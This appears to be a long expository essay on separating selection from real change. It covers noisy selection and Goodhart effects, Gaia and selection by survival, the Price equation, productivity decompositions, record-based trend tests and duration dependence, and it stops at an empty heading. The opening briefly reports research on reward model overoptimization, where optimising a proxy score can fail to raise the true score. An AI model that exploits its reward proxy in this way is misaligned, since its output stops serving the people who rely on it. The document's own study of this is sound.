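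*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found signs of more than simple noise in language models. The researchers optimised answers for a proxy score and checked them against a "gold" score that stood in for the truth. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would always rise with it, but in some runs it did not. Either the noise was not normally distributed, or the optimisation was finding answers that did well on the proxy for some other reason.

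### When selection on a noisy score still works

A noisy score can still be well worth using. With a perfect score, the top tenth of houses would average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean in quality. With a score that is half noise, they average 1.24, so the town gets about 71 per cent of the possible gain.

The gain doesn't depend on normal distributions. If the noise is independent of quality, a better house is at least as likely to clear a cutoff as a worse one. Keeping only the houses above the cutoff therefore can't lower average quality, and raises it whenever better houses are more likely to pass.

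With normal noise, stricter selection also keeps paying, even though the score predicts less and less among the houses that remain. These are the figures for a reliability of one half:

| Houses kept | Average true quality, in standard deviations of quality | Correlation of score and quality among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.30 |
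| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.25 |

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this the benign case, because quality grows without limit while the correlation goes to zero.

Other kinds of noise can make strict selection worse than mild selection. Suppose true soundness is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the surveyor's instrument is exact except that one time in a hundred it adds 1,000 points. The houses that score above 90 have an average soundness of about 91. Those that score above 1,000 have an average soundness of 50, the same as the whole town, because only faulty readings exceed 1,000. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (2019) proves that for any bounded quality there is some noise that makes a stricter cutoff no better than no selection, while a looser one helps.

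If the noise is independent and *log-concave*, a higher score is always at least as good a sign of quality as a lower one, whatever the distribution of quality. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the noise's density never curves upwards, which is true of normal, exponential and uniform noise but not of power laws. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives this condition as sufficient, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that it is also necessary if the guarantee is to hold for every distribution of quality. Heavy tails are the main danger in practice, because the very highest scores can then be nearly all error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the tails of several models that score AI answers and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but warned that future sources of such scores might differ.

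The assumption that error is independent of quality is harder to justify. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the effects of light and heavy tails, calls it implausible, because a measure that works in ordinary cases often behaves differently in unusual ones. Even when scores are unbiased, the spread of the errors can depend on quality, and a higher cutoff can then retain worse items. Suppose half of the houses are sound and always score exactly 80, while the other half are poor and average 60, with a standard deviation of 20. A cutoff of 70 keeps every sound house and about 31 per cent of the poor ones, so roughly three in four of the retained houses are sound. Raising the cutoff to 90 keeps about 7 per cent of the poor houses and none of the sound ones.

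## Does survival explain a trait, or only why we observe it?

The street lamps still working after ten months are nearly all sturdy because the fragile ones have failed. But each sturdy lamp has been sturdy since its first day because of how the factory made it. Much of the dispute about Gaia is over which of these two kinds of explanation survival can give for a whole biosphere, when we have only one to observe.

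### A class of children who can read

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a classroom. Suppose a school admits children to a class only if they can already read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the class can read, because the school turned away the children who couldn't. It doesn't explain why Anna, one of the children in the class, can read; she can read because someone taught her.

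Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, use the example of a music exam to illustrate how the two answers are compatible. The admission rule explains why the class contains these children rather than other children who can't read, while Anna's lessons explain why Anna herself can read rather than being unable to.

Richard Lewontin had already made this distinction between theories of evolution. A *transformational* explanation describes how individuals changed. Lamarck, for example, supposed that animals altered their organs by using them. A *variational* explanation, such as Darwin's, describes how the make-up of a population changed because some members did better than others. The loss of shoddy old houses is a variational explanation for the quality of those still standing, while renovation is a transformational one.

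Suppose, using invented numbers, that life starts on 100 planets and happens to stabilise the climate on half of them. A planet with this regulation has an 80 per cent chance of staying inhabited for four billion years, and a planet without it has a 10 per cent chance. At the end, 40 regulated planets and 5 unregulated ones are still inhabited, so the share with regulation has risen from 50 to 89 per cent. The loss of the other planets fully explains this rise. But this variational explanation doesn't explain how life came to stabilise the climate on any of the 40, because life did so there from the start.

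### Close to the anthropic principle

Arthur and Nicholson think that selection by survival, as an explanation of Earth, is "basically an anthropic principle", meaning that observers can only find themselves where conditions allow observers. Life may also have started on Mars and Venus and failed there, while on Earth it lasted because of some unspecified helpful feature or luck. In their earlier work on simulated ecosystems, Arthur and Nicholson called the result "tautological Gaia". Arthur and Wilkinson call it "(almost) a tautological observation" that survivors have properties that let them survive. They think selection by survival explains much more if the survivors also change.

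It is a tautology that whatever survived was able to survive, but not that survivors differ from the rest. If all 100 planets had the same 45 per cent chance of surviving, about half of the survivors would have regulation, just as at the start. So the claim that regulation is more common among old biospheres could be false, and we could check it with a large catalogue of planets, but not with only one. The right probability that an inhabited planet has regulation is still 89 per cent, but only for someone who already knows the survival chances of 80 and 10 per cent, and our own survival doesn't reveal either number. The anthropic label therefore fits the argument about Earth better than the argument about planets in general.

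Hermida and Okasha make a related point with a coin biased towards heads. If someone flips it once and it lands heads, it is unclear how anyone could tell whether this was because of the bias or by chance. With many flips we could tell. Similarly, a biosphere may have a trait that helps it last and yet have lasted by luck. (In the invented example, 5 of the 50 regulated planets would have survived without regulation.) Hermida and Okasha conclude that a theory of selection on a single biosphere seems impossible to test. This is right if the only evidence is that the biosphere survived, but perhaps too strong otherwise, because geologists can study how the climate recovered from a particular shock and whether living things had a part in it.

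Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, compares asking why Earth stayed habitable to asking why one always sees roads when driving. The anthropic answer, that we could only be on a habitable planet, settles the "why", but we can still ask how Earth came to differ from a version of itself where life died out.

Arthur also uses his letter lock to argue against luck as the explanation. The Milky Way has about 10¹² stars. If each star had one planet and each planet got one random try, we could expect to hit a phrase of only about eight letters, not 23. If a self-regulating biosphere is as unlikely as hitting a longer phrase, there are too few planets to make one probable. But nobody knows how unlikely it is. Arthur allows that there may be many self-regulating arrangements, in which case luck might be enough.

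### Does selection need a population?

Doolittle treats natural selection as an increase in the frequency of the selected type, which can happen because that type becomes more numerous or because the others become fewer. He would therefore add differences in persistence to Lewontin's conditions and count a thing's resemblance to its earlier self as a form of inheritance. In *A Pricean formalization of Gaia*, Bourrat also extends natural selection to evolution without reproduction, and argues that Gaia can have adaptations if selection acts on its parts, such as ecosystems.

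Hermida and Okasha criticise this programme but accept much of it. They accept that selection by persistence alone within a population is real selection. They also accept that a trait that arose as a side effect can have a function for a larger unit, provided it makes that unit last. Suppose grey squirrels forage better than red ones and drive them extinct. The grey species has outlasted the red one, but only because individual grey squirrels outcompeted individual red ones. By contrast, if widespread species last longer because no single disaster reaches all their members, being widespread is an advantage of the species itself.

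They object to populations that have only ever had one member, not to those that have shrunk to one. When a single dodo was left, selection still explained why the population contained a flightless bird rather than a different bird that could fly. Earth's biosphere has always been a population of one, so the alternative is the same biosphere with different features. They therefore classify an account of how it came to regulate the climate as transformational, like an account of Anna's reading lessons.

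Doolittle replies that there was once a population, because the last universal common ancestor of all known life was already a fairly sophisticated cell and must have had rivals, whose descendants all died out. He suggests that its line outlasted the others partly because its members could take up one another's genes and shared a biochemistry, which makes most organisms edible to some other organism.

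Hermida and Okasha argue that any rivals to the surviving line of life must have gone extinct very early, whereas most of the traits that Gaia theory tries to explain are younger. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton, 2025) puts the common ancestor at about 4.2 billion years ago and the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis at about 3 billion. Selection among the early lines could therefore explain why all life shares a genetic code, but not why the level of oxygen is stable. As Doolittle points out, branches of the surviving line have gone on competing ever since. But this explains only which branches are left, and the biosphere they make up is still a single item.

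### A simulation of rival cycles

Doolittle's other approach is to look for selection among the chemical cycles that organisms maintain. According to Arthur, the modern nitrogen cycle is about 2.7 billion years old, although very different species now carry out its steps. Doolittle sums this up as "it's the song, not the singer". There are several such cycles, and they can differ in how well they last. But Hermida and Okasha object that it is hard to tell which cycles are rival versions of the same thing and which work together.

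Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, built a model that offers an answer. It contains an imaginary nutrient in three forms and four species that convert one form into another:

- species A turns form 1 into form 2
- species B turns form 2 back into form 1
- species C turns form 1 into form 3
- species D turns form 3 into form 2.

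A and B recycle the nutrient in a short loop, while C, D and B recycle it in a longer one. Some individuals in each species carry a gene for the conversion and others don't.

Both loops need B, so it is unclear from the chemistry alone whether they are two cycles or one. The researchers distinguish them by their effect on the climate. The by-products of A and B slowly use up a reservoir, much as warming might melt a frozen store of greenhouse gas. When the reservoir runs out, a climate variable jumps and its own feedback keeps it high. Above a certain level, this variable suppresses species C, which breaks the longer loop.

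The short loop displaced the long one in a run where the climate changed ten times more slowly than the biology, but not in an otherwise identical run where it changed twenty times more slowly. Further results came from averaging 1,000 runs for each of many combinations of settings. With the climate effect switched off, recycling was greatest when natural selection strongly favoured the converting genes, so it was just a by-product of ordinary selection. With the effect at full strength, the short loop generally displaced the long one, even though natural selection never favoured its genes over those of the long loop. This did not benefit life, since the average amount of the nutrient fell.

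The researchers wrote the harm to species C into the model's rules, so the model shows that one cycle *can* displace another in this way, but not that any cycle has. They think something similar happened a little over two billion years ago, when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and made most of the planet uninhabitable for communities that had lived without it. They say this example fits their definition only loosely.

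Boyle and colleagues are also careful about how far the idea goes. The process needs four things to happen: an interaction between life and its environment must arise, withstand local natural selection, last long enough to affect the climate, and then gain or lose from that effect. Their best guess for the probability of all four, from a separate model, is about 1 in 20. They expect it to matter only in rare, major reorganisations of the planet's chemistry, and don't claim that it could build a complex adaptation step by step. Ordinary selection can still favour organisms that eventually ruin the planet. (Doolittle, whose theory the work supports, was the journal's editor for Boyle and colleagues' paper.)

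If the cycles are the items, this is selection among several items, as in the classroom. If the biosphere is the item, it has changed from one state to another. Hermida and Okasha can therefore be right that a single biosphere is not subject to natural selection, and Bourrat right that selection among its parts can shape it. Lenton says much the same, that any change in the whole can also be described as selection and change among its parts. (The Price equation makes this exact.)

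### Survivors that change

Doolittle also proposes that survivors gain further traits while they last, but that alone doesn't give them a tendency to improve. Lenton objects that differential survival "does not explain any *tendency to acquire*" the traits that help a biosphere last.

To see his point, suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each start with one stabilising feedback. In every age, each planet is equally likely to gain or lose one feedback, and a planet with none left dies. After three ages, 125 planets have four feedbacks, 250 have two and 625 are dead. The 375 survivors average 2.67 feedbacks, and each has more than it started with. These planets really have changed, unlike the street lamps. But a gain was never more likely than a loss, and if we count each dead planet as zero, the average over all 1,000 is still one. In the next age, a survivor is again as likely to lose a feedback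 as to gain one.

With one rule changed, a planet that loses its last feedback nearly freezes over but recovers with one feedback. All 1,000 planets remain, and after three ages they average 2 feedbacks. The average keeps rising because a planet can build on its gains but can't fall below one feedback. These planets do tend to improve, because of what they keep through a disaster. Lenton argues that an explanation of Gaia needs a mechanism of this sort inside the system, with a source of variation and some memory of past states.

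The philosopher Karen Neander had made a similar point in reply to Sober. A school admits a class once, but natural selection repeats, and each round changes what can arise in the next. Suppose a useful trait needs two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a thousand. While only one individual in a thousand carries the first mutation, the pair newly arises in about one birth in a million. Once selection has spread the first mutation to everyone, the pair arises in one birth in a thousand. Selection made the combination a thousand times more likely to appear, even though it did not cause the second mutation. The classroom equivalent would be if the admitted children taught their younger siblings to read, and the siblings applied the following year.

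A defender of Sober could reply that an organism with both mutations would probably never have been born if selection had gone differently, so selection has not given any individual a trait it would otherwise have lacked. The success of this reply depends on what counts as the same organism in a different history, which no experiment could settle. The reply is weaker for a biosphere, because the same biosphere exists before and after each disaster. If memory makes it more stable, then memory explains how that individual biosphere got its stability.

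### Cumulative selection without reproduction

Arthur takes the term *cumulative selection* from Neander and treats natural selection as one example of it. The general process needs random variation, states that differ in durability, and some memory, but not reproduction or more than one item.

Bouchard's example of Pando, a quaking aspen, shows how this could work. Pando's trunks all grow from a single root system and cover about 40 hectares. New trunks come up within 30 to 40 metres of old ones, and trunks in bad spots, such as where animals graze, die sooner. The grove therefore gets denser where trunks do well. If new trunks could come up anywhere, they would reach the good spots only by luck, and the grove would not steadily get denser there.

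Critics reply that one could just as well treat the trunks as a population of asexual organisms, which would make this ordinary natural selection. Arthur agrees that Pando alone doesn't justify a new theory. A model of animals and their microbes is a better case for one. Animals with more helpful microbes leave more offspring, but all the microbes go into a common pool, from which the young pick up theirs at random. The young resemble their own parents no more than anyone else's, so Lewontin's condition on inheritance fails. But the average number of microbes per animal is similar from one generation to the next, which is enough memory for cumulative selection. Arthur also counts the usual training of neural networks by many small corrections to their parameters as an example, although he grants that these changes are not purely random.

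Arthur's definition also removes much of the disagreement with Doolittle. It excludes plain survival, but Doolittle mostly has in mind lineages that keep changing. The number of species in a lineage rises and falls at random, lineages with many species probably last longer, and a lineage remains the same lineage after each change. By Arthur's definition, such a lineage can undergo cumulative selection. Arthur says that meeting the conditions makes this explanation possible but doesn't show that it is correct.

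### What evidence could settle

Whether to call any of this "natural selection" is mostly a question about words. Hermida and Okasha deny that sequential selection is Darwinian but say it may still be a valid and important idea. Lenton says he doesn't mind about the label, and Arthur and Wilkinson call it irrelevant. Doolittle cares more, because he thinks evolutionary biologists will take Gaia seriously only if natural selection explains it. Arthur and Wilkinson doubt that stretching the definition will persuade them.

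The same goes for whether one can "select" with only one item. Hermida and Okasha say that a new stable state is not chosen from among several existing ones, and Arthur replies that a person can select a dish from a single menu. They don't disagree about what happens to the planet. The vocabulary can also mislead, because Lenton prefers to reserve the name "sequential selection" for the version with memory. His claim that sequential selection can make systems more stable over time therefore doesn't contradict Arthur and Nicholson's claim that plain sequential selection, without memory, can't.

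How much a biosphere keeps through its disasters is an empirical question. Survival alone can raise the average among inhabited planets only by removing some of them, so the share of planets still inhabited should fall with age. If biospheres carry memory through disasters, Arthur and Nicholson expect this share to stay roughly constant while the chemical traces of life slowly get stronger. Lenton expects some early losses before the share levels off. Testing either prediction would require a large catalogue of inhabited planets with known ages, but Earth is the only inhabited planet known so far.

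Lenton thinks Earth's record fits a biosphere with memory. New kinds of metabolism appeared quickly between 3.5 and 3 billion years ago and more slowly afterwards, and background extinction rates have fallen over the past half-billion years. This is weak evidence. Innovation would also slow down if there were a limited number of workable kinds of metabolism and the easy ones evolved first. Lenton himself warns that outside shocks, such as meteorites, have also changed over time, and that a planet with observers on it is a biased sample.

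He also proposes a test that doesn't require the planets' ages. Stars like the Sun slowly brighten, so the zone in which a lifeless planet could have liquid water moves outwards. If biospheres are usually short-lived, the inhabited planets we find should be spread evenly across this zone. If they last for billions of years, more of them should be near its inner edge, because the zone moves outwards while their orbits stay the same. Slow evolution of life could also crowd inhabited planets near the inner edge, but it could not keep a planet inhabited after the zone had moved past it. An inhabited planet closer to its star than the inner edge would therefore be much better evidence that life can keep a planet habitable, provided astronomers have located the edge correctly.

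## How can real change be separated from selection in data?

No one has a catalogue of planets to test these ideas about Gaia, but there is plenty of data on firms, machines, temperatures and people looking for work. Researchers in those fields have long had to separate selection from change. The simplest approach is a kind of accounting that splits an observed change into parts that add up to it exactly.

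### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in an average into two parts. Let *Z* be an item's trait. Let Ω be its relative growth, which is the number of items it leaves at the end divided by the average number left per item. Then

change in the average of *Z* = Cov(Ω, *Z*) + E[Ω Δ*Z*].

The covariance term measures selection and is positive when items with more of the trait leave more items behind. In the second term, Δ*Z* is the change in an item's own trait or, if items reproduce, the trait difference between parent and offspring.

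Bourrat stresses that the equation needs only a mapping between two sets of items, so it also applies without reproduction. An item that disappears has an Ω of 0, and an item that survives has an Ω of 1 divided by the share that survives. Under pure survival the second term is zero, because the survivors have not changed and the other items have no weight. The selection term therefore accounts for the whole change in the average.

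In the invented example of 100 planets, 45 stayed inhabited, so each of those has an Ω of 100/45. Let *Z* be 1 for a planet where life regulates the climate and 0 otherwise. The average of Ω*Z* is then 40/45, and subtracting the original average of *Z*, 50/100, gives a covariance of 0.39, which is the whole rise from 50 to 89 per cent. The same equation, with the hazard as the trait, gives the rule for the street lamps that the mean hazard drops each month by the variance divided by 1 − *m*.

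The split is harder to interpret when items change and disappear in the same period. In the example of the 1,000 planets, each starts with one stabilising feedback and is equally likely to gain or lose one. After the first age, 500 planets have two feedbacks and the other 500 have none and die, so the average among living planets has risen from 1 to 2. All the planets were the same at the start, so the selection term is zero. The equation therefore counts the entire rise as within-item change, even though gains were no more likely than losses.

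An equally exact version uses *Z*′, the trait at the end of the age but before any planet is removed:

change in the average of *Z* = Cov(Ω, *Z*′) + E[Δ*Z*].

Now the selection term is 1 and the second term is zero, because gains and losses cancel over all 1,000 planets. The first version measures the feedback that each surviving planet gained, while the second measures the tendency of all planets to gain feedbacks, which was zero. The second version also requires knowing the final trait of every lost item. This is easy for planets that died because they had no feedbacks, but usually impossible for demolished houses.

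Bourrat also prefers the unweighted average of the changes, because the weights Ω are part of selection. He writes the selection term as the product of heritability, the trait's effect on growth, and the trait's variance. These correspond to Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and if any of them is zero, the whole term is zero.

Gaia is a single item, so the variance is zero and any change in the planet is within-item change. Bourrat then divides the planet into parts. Suppose it has four ecosystems of equal size, all dark, and one of them turns light. The light share of the planet rises by 0.25, and this is within-item change whether the item is the planet or an ecosystem. Next, the light ecosystem doubles in size and replaces one of the dark ones, which raises the light share by another 0.25. For the planet this is again within-item change, but among the ecosystems it is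 all selection, since none of them changed colour. Both descriptions are correct. However, selection among the parts doesn't always change the whole, because gains in one place can cancel losses elsewhere.

The equation holds for any data, so it cannot show what caused a change. If the sturdy houses in a town happened to have blue doors, the share of blue doors would rise as the flimsy houses fell down. This would appear as selection in the equation, although door colour does not help a house stand.

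### Items that enter and leave

Most collections also gain new items. Economists have several formulas for this, because they want to know how much of a country's growth in productivity comes from firms improving and how much from better firms replacing worse ones. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, divide the change in an average into three parts:

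change = (survivors' average at the end − survivors' average at the start)
+ entrants' share × (entrants' average − survivors' average at the end)
+ leavers' share × (survivors' average at the start − leavers' average).

Suppose a workshop has three machines with failure rates of 12, 8 and 4 per cent. It scraps the worst and buys one with a failure rate of 3 per cent. The average falls from 8 to 5 per cent. The two machines that stayed average 6 per cent at both dates, so within-item change contributes nothing. Exit lowers the average by 2 points, a third of the gap between 12 and 6, and entry lowers it by 1 point, a third of the gap between 6 and 3.

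Older formulas divide the same fall differently because they compare entrants and leavers with a single reference level instead of with the survivors at the same date.

| Entrants and leavers compared with | Survivors | Exit | Entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors at the same date | 0 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −3 |
| Average of the two dates (6.5) | 0 | −1.83 | −1.17 | −3 |
| Average at the first date (8) | 0 | −1.33 | −1.67 | −3 |

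In all three rows the parts add up to the total change, so arithmetic can't show which is best. Melitz and Polanec argue for the first because each of its parts measures something definite. The contribution of entry, for example, is how much the entrants raise or lower the final average.

They support this with a case in which every firm improves at the same rate. In workshop terms, suppose three machines each have a failure rate of 8 per cent. The workshop replaces one with an identical machine, and the failure rate of every machine, old or new, falls to 5 per cent. The replacement makes no difference, and the first formula attributes none of the improvement to entry or exit. The second attributes half a percentage point to each, and the third attributes a whole point to entry.

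The choice of formula matters when the survivors improve a lot. Melitz and Polanec studied Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, with 2,677 surviving firms, 1,903 entrants and 1,191 that closed. Labour productivity rose by about 50 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm). Their own formula attributes 44.9 of these points to the survivors, 7.7 to exit and −2.3 to entry, because new firms were less productive than established firms in the same year. The formula that uses the first-year average attributes 9.9 points to entry. Over the first year, the three formulas gave similar figures for entry, between −2.2 and −2.9.

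About 12 of the survivors' 44.9 points came from shifts in employment between firms rather than changes within them. When productive firms grow and unproductive ones shrink, the average weighted by employment rises even if no firm improves. An average weighted by size or use can therefore contain a composition effect even if nothing enters or leaves.

No formula of this kind can explain why the entrants are good. Suppose a factory's new machines have failure rates spread evenly from 0 to 16 per cent, and an inspector rejects all those above 6. The machines that reach the workshop then have rates spread evenly from 0 to 6, with an average of 3. If the factory instead improved its methods so that all its new machines had rates spread evenly from 0 to 6, the inspector would reject none and the workshop would get the same distribution. To tell a stricter filter from a change in the process, someone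 has to look at the rejects, which are five in every eight machines in the first case and none in the second.

Measurement luck would also appear in the accounts as within-item change. When a town rescores its top tenth of houses, their average falls through regression toward the mean, even though the houses have not changed.

### Testing for a trend with record highs and lows

Researchers can go beyond describing an apparent change and test whether an unchanged process could have produced it. The 1/*n* rule for records allows one such test without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Eleven record highs in 100 observations, for example, would be suspicious, because 100 independent draws from the same distribution would produce only 5.2 on average.

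F. G. Foster and A. Stuart improved on this in 1954 by counting record lows as well. R Documentation's *Foster-Stuart and Diersen-Trenkler Tests*, the manual page for a modern version, describes their two statistics:

*d* = record highs − record lows
*s* = record highs + record lows.

If the whole series drifts upwards, highs become more common and lows rarer, so *d* grows. If the values instead spread out more around the same average, both highs and lows become more common, so *s* grows while *d* stays near zero.

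Leave out the first draw, which is both a high and a low. When nothing changes, each later draw is as likely to be a record low as a record high, so the average of *d* is zero. Records at different draws are then independent events, as Wergen notes, so the variances for the separate draws simply add up:

Var(*d*) = 2 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

For 100 draws, the standard deviation of *d* is 2.9. A series with nine highs and two lows has a *d* of 7, which is 2.4 standard deviations from zero and fairly good evidence of an upward trend.

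The test ignores most of the data. The second draw, for instance, is always either a record high or a record low, and without a trend the two are equally likely, so it adds little information. Some later versions therefore give more weight to late records, which are rarer. Others also read the series backwards, because an upward trend then produces too many record lows. When the full data are available, methods that use every value can often detect a smaller trend. But sometimes people care about the records themselves, as in research on floods, an example van Dantzig and Hemelrijk (1954) gave in *Comment on the paper*.

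### What slow warming does to temperature records

Temperatures suit this method well because weather stations keep all their readings, not just the extreme ones. Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012), in *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, compared each calendar day or month with the same day or month in other years. Readings a year apart are close to independent, so the 1/*n* rule should hold in an unchanging climate.

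For warming they used the linear drift model, with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ whose mean rises by *c* degrees a year. If the rise is slow, the chance of a record high in year *n* is about

1/*n* + 0.48 × (*c*/σ) × √ln(*n*²/8π).

The chance of a record low is smaller than 1/*n* by the same amount. That amount depends on *c*/σ, the yearly rise relative to the ordinary year-to-year variation.

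In monthly averages from 1,217 American stations between 1960 and 2010, the temperature rose by 0.018 degrees a year and the standard deviation was 1.88 degrees, so *c*/σ was about 0.01. In an unchanging climate, the chance of a record high in the 45th year of a series is 0.022. Warming at this rate adds 0.010, which makes record highs about 1.45 times as common and record lows a little over half as common. A modest drift can therefore have a large effect on records, since the mean has by then moved by less than half a standard deviation.

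| United States, 2000–2010 | Observed | Predicted with warming | Unchanging climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record highs, relative to 1/*n* rule | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1 |
| Record lows, relative to 1/*n* rule | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1 |

The observed ratio of highs to lows was about 3.1, but it would have been 4.9 without the cold year of 2009, so one year can noticeably change even an average over more than a thousand stations. Neighbouring stations share the same weather, and Wergen and colleagues estimate that there were only 20 to 25 independent stations.

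An earlier analysis examined daily temperatures in Europe from 1976 to 2005. After 30 years of an unchanging climate, a station would set record highs on about one calendar day in 30, or 12 days a year. The observed average was 17, so warming accounted for about 5 of them.

In American daily temperatures, however, warming had no significant effect on the number of records. Daily temperatures vary much more than monthly averages, with a standard deviation of about 5 degrees, so *c*/σ is less than half as large. A real trend may therefore be present even when a test doesn't detect one.

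The size of the records was also a poorer guide to warming than their number. In European daily data from 1980 to 2010, the average record high and the average record low were about equally extreme over the whole year, with no visible effect of warming. The effect did appear in summer, but winter temperatures have a long cold tail, so very low records remained possible.

### When the record test misleads

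The test can't be run on a book of best results alone, because that contains no lows. It also assumes that all values are drawn from the same distribution. If each value is the best of that year's attempts, a growing number of attempts will produce too many highs. A new measuring instrument could have the same effect, so the test can show that something has changed but can't identify what.

The test can also find a trend that isn't there if each value depends on the last, as in a random walk. Record highs and lows are equally likely in such a walk, but any one walk tends to wander in one direction and set many records of one kind. Over 100 steps the standard deviation of *d* is roughly 15 instead of 2.9, so a *d* of 7, which looked like fairly good evidence, would be unremarkable. Real drift shows up in the long run, but a short series may not be enough to detect it. Majumdar, Schehr and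 Wergen (2012) report in *Record statistics and persistence for a random walk with a drift* that when a walk's steps have finite variance, upward drift makes the number of records grow in proportion to the length of the series instead of its square root.

### What each design rules out

Choosing better data often helps more than using a cleverer test. Each of these designs removes one way retained items can seem to improve.

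| Design | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the same items at both dates | Items entering or leaving | Luck in the first score, and items lost in between |
| Test the retained items again | Luck that doesn't recur | Errors that recur on every test |
| Count every attempt | A better best result from more attempts | Attempts that depend on one another |
| Compare new items before any filtering | A stricter retention rule | A change in how people measure |

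If no item is lost, a change in the average of a fixed group can't be a composition effect. If some items drop out, the group has to be fixed at the start, and the analysis must include what happened to the lost items. Someone who followed only the surviving planets, for example, would miss the 500 that lost their feedback.

Following the same items over time can also mislead when the outcome of interest is what removes them. A lamp with a constant hazard that fails in its fifth month, for example, has a record of four working months and then a failure. Every lamp's record ends in failure, so an analyst who compared each lamp only with itself would find that failures always come last and wrongly conclude that lamps wear out. *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (2025) uses simulated job seekers to compare a plain regression, one that controls for each person's characteristics, and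 one that compares people only with themselves. The plain regression is biased because it ignores differences between people. The full title also refers to a "within-estimation duration bias", so comparing people only with themselves is not automatically safe.

A fresh test removes luck from the retained items' scores, but it has to come before any attempt to improve them. If the town picks the top tenth of houses, renovates them and scores them again a year later, regression toward the mean alone could make it look as if the renovation had damaged them. The town needs one score to choose the houses, a second before the renovation to set the starting point, and a third afterwards. Only a difference between the second and third scores is evidence of change.

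An analyst who knows the number of attempts can calculate how much the best result should improve by chance. If a workshop builds 10 prototypes one year and 100 the next, with normally distributed quality, the best should rise from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. But the difference between the two best results is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.73, compared with 0.33 for the difference between the two years' averages. A workshop that has kept the scores of all its prototypes should therefore compare the averages instead.

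The most direct evidence of process change comes from random samples of new items from each period, taken before any are rejected. Sometimes the outcome is unknown for rejected items. A university, for example, doesn't know what degree results its rejected applicants would have earned. It could admit a few applicants at random, whatever their exam scores, and track their results. This would mean accepting some weaker students, which is presumably why few institutions do it.

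### When each item has only one lifetime

Some data can't separate selection from change, however large the sample. For example, the longer people have been unemployed, the less likely they are to find a job in the next week. Each person's chances may really fall, perhaps because their skills fade or employers distrust long gaps. Economists call this *true duration dependence*. Or each person's chances may stay the same while the most employable people find work first, which economists call *spurious duration dependence*.

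Bijwaard, Ridder and Woutersen (2013), in *A Simple GMM Estimator for the Semiparametric Mixed Proportional Hazard Model*, recall an example from the economist Tony Lancaster in which selection and real change fit the same distribution of durations. Lamps in two towns can serve as a similar example. In one town, each lamp has a constant hazard, but the hazards vary between lamps and follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. In the other, all lamps are identical and get sturdier with use, so each has a hazard of 1/(1 + *t*) after *t* years. The share of lamps still working after *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*) in both towns, so someone with a complete and accurate list of lamp lifetimes could not tell which town it came from.

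Elbers and Ridder proved in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence* (1982) that real change can be separated from selection if the hazard also depends on an observed variable. Hausman and Woutersen's short review, *The Proportional Hazard Model in Economics* (2005), states that a single yes-or-no variable is enough, provided that the hidden differences don't depend on it.

To see why, suppose both towns run a random half of their lamps at a higher voltage that doubles each lamp's hazard. The table gives annual failure rates among the lamps still working.

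| Years | Normal voltage, either town | High voltage, mixed lamps | High voltage, identical lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

High-voltage lamps always fail at twice the normal rate if all the lamps are identical. But if some lamps are more fragile than others, the higher voltage removes the fragile ones sooner, and the ratio of the two failure rates falls from 2 towards 1. A falling ratio therefore shows that the lamps have hidden differences.

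But this works only if the voltage multiplies every lamp's hazard by the same factor at every age. Identical lamps could show the same falling ratio as the mixed lamps if the effect of the voltage faded with age. The same problem arises in the trial of hormones and heart disease, where the hazard ratio fell over the years. Using the theorem to attribute that fall to hidden differences between the women requires assuming that the harm from the hormones never changed, which was the point in dispute.

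Elbers and Ridder also had to assume that the hidden hazards have a finite average. Without that assumption, the ratio doesn't shrink for some extreme distributions. In one of them, every lamp has a constant hazard, and if a voltage multiplies each hazard by *k*, a share e^(−√(*kt*)) of the lamps still work after *t* years. If the voltage quadruples every hazard, the high-voltage lamps as a group fail at exactly twice the normal rate at all times. Identical lamps that get sturdier with use would produce the same data if the voltage only doubled their hazard.

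Even when the separation is possible in theory, it may need a very large amount of data. Kortram, van Rooij and colleagues (1995), in *Constructive identification of the mixed proportional hazards model*, proved that the answer does not depend continuously on the observed distributions, so a tiny difference in the data can lead to a very different explanation. Bijwaard and colleagues describe estimators that use only durations close to zero to estimate a crucial part of the model. The error of these estimators shrinks at best about as fast as *N*^(−2/5) for *N* observations, instead of the usual *N*^(−1/2). Making the estimate ten times as precise therefore takes over 300 times as much data, instead of the usual 100 times. The situation improves if the hazard at the start is neither zero nor infinite, which also makes the assumption of a finite average unnecessary.

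Results therefore depend on the model as well as the data. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) compares workers who received different amounts of notice before being laid off. It attributes almost three-quarters of the fall in the job-finding rate over the first 24 weeks to a real decline in each person's chances. After 36 weeks, the observed rate keeps falling but the estimated individual rate stays constant, so selection explains the later decline.

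### Seeing the same item more than once

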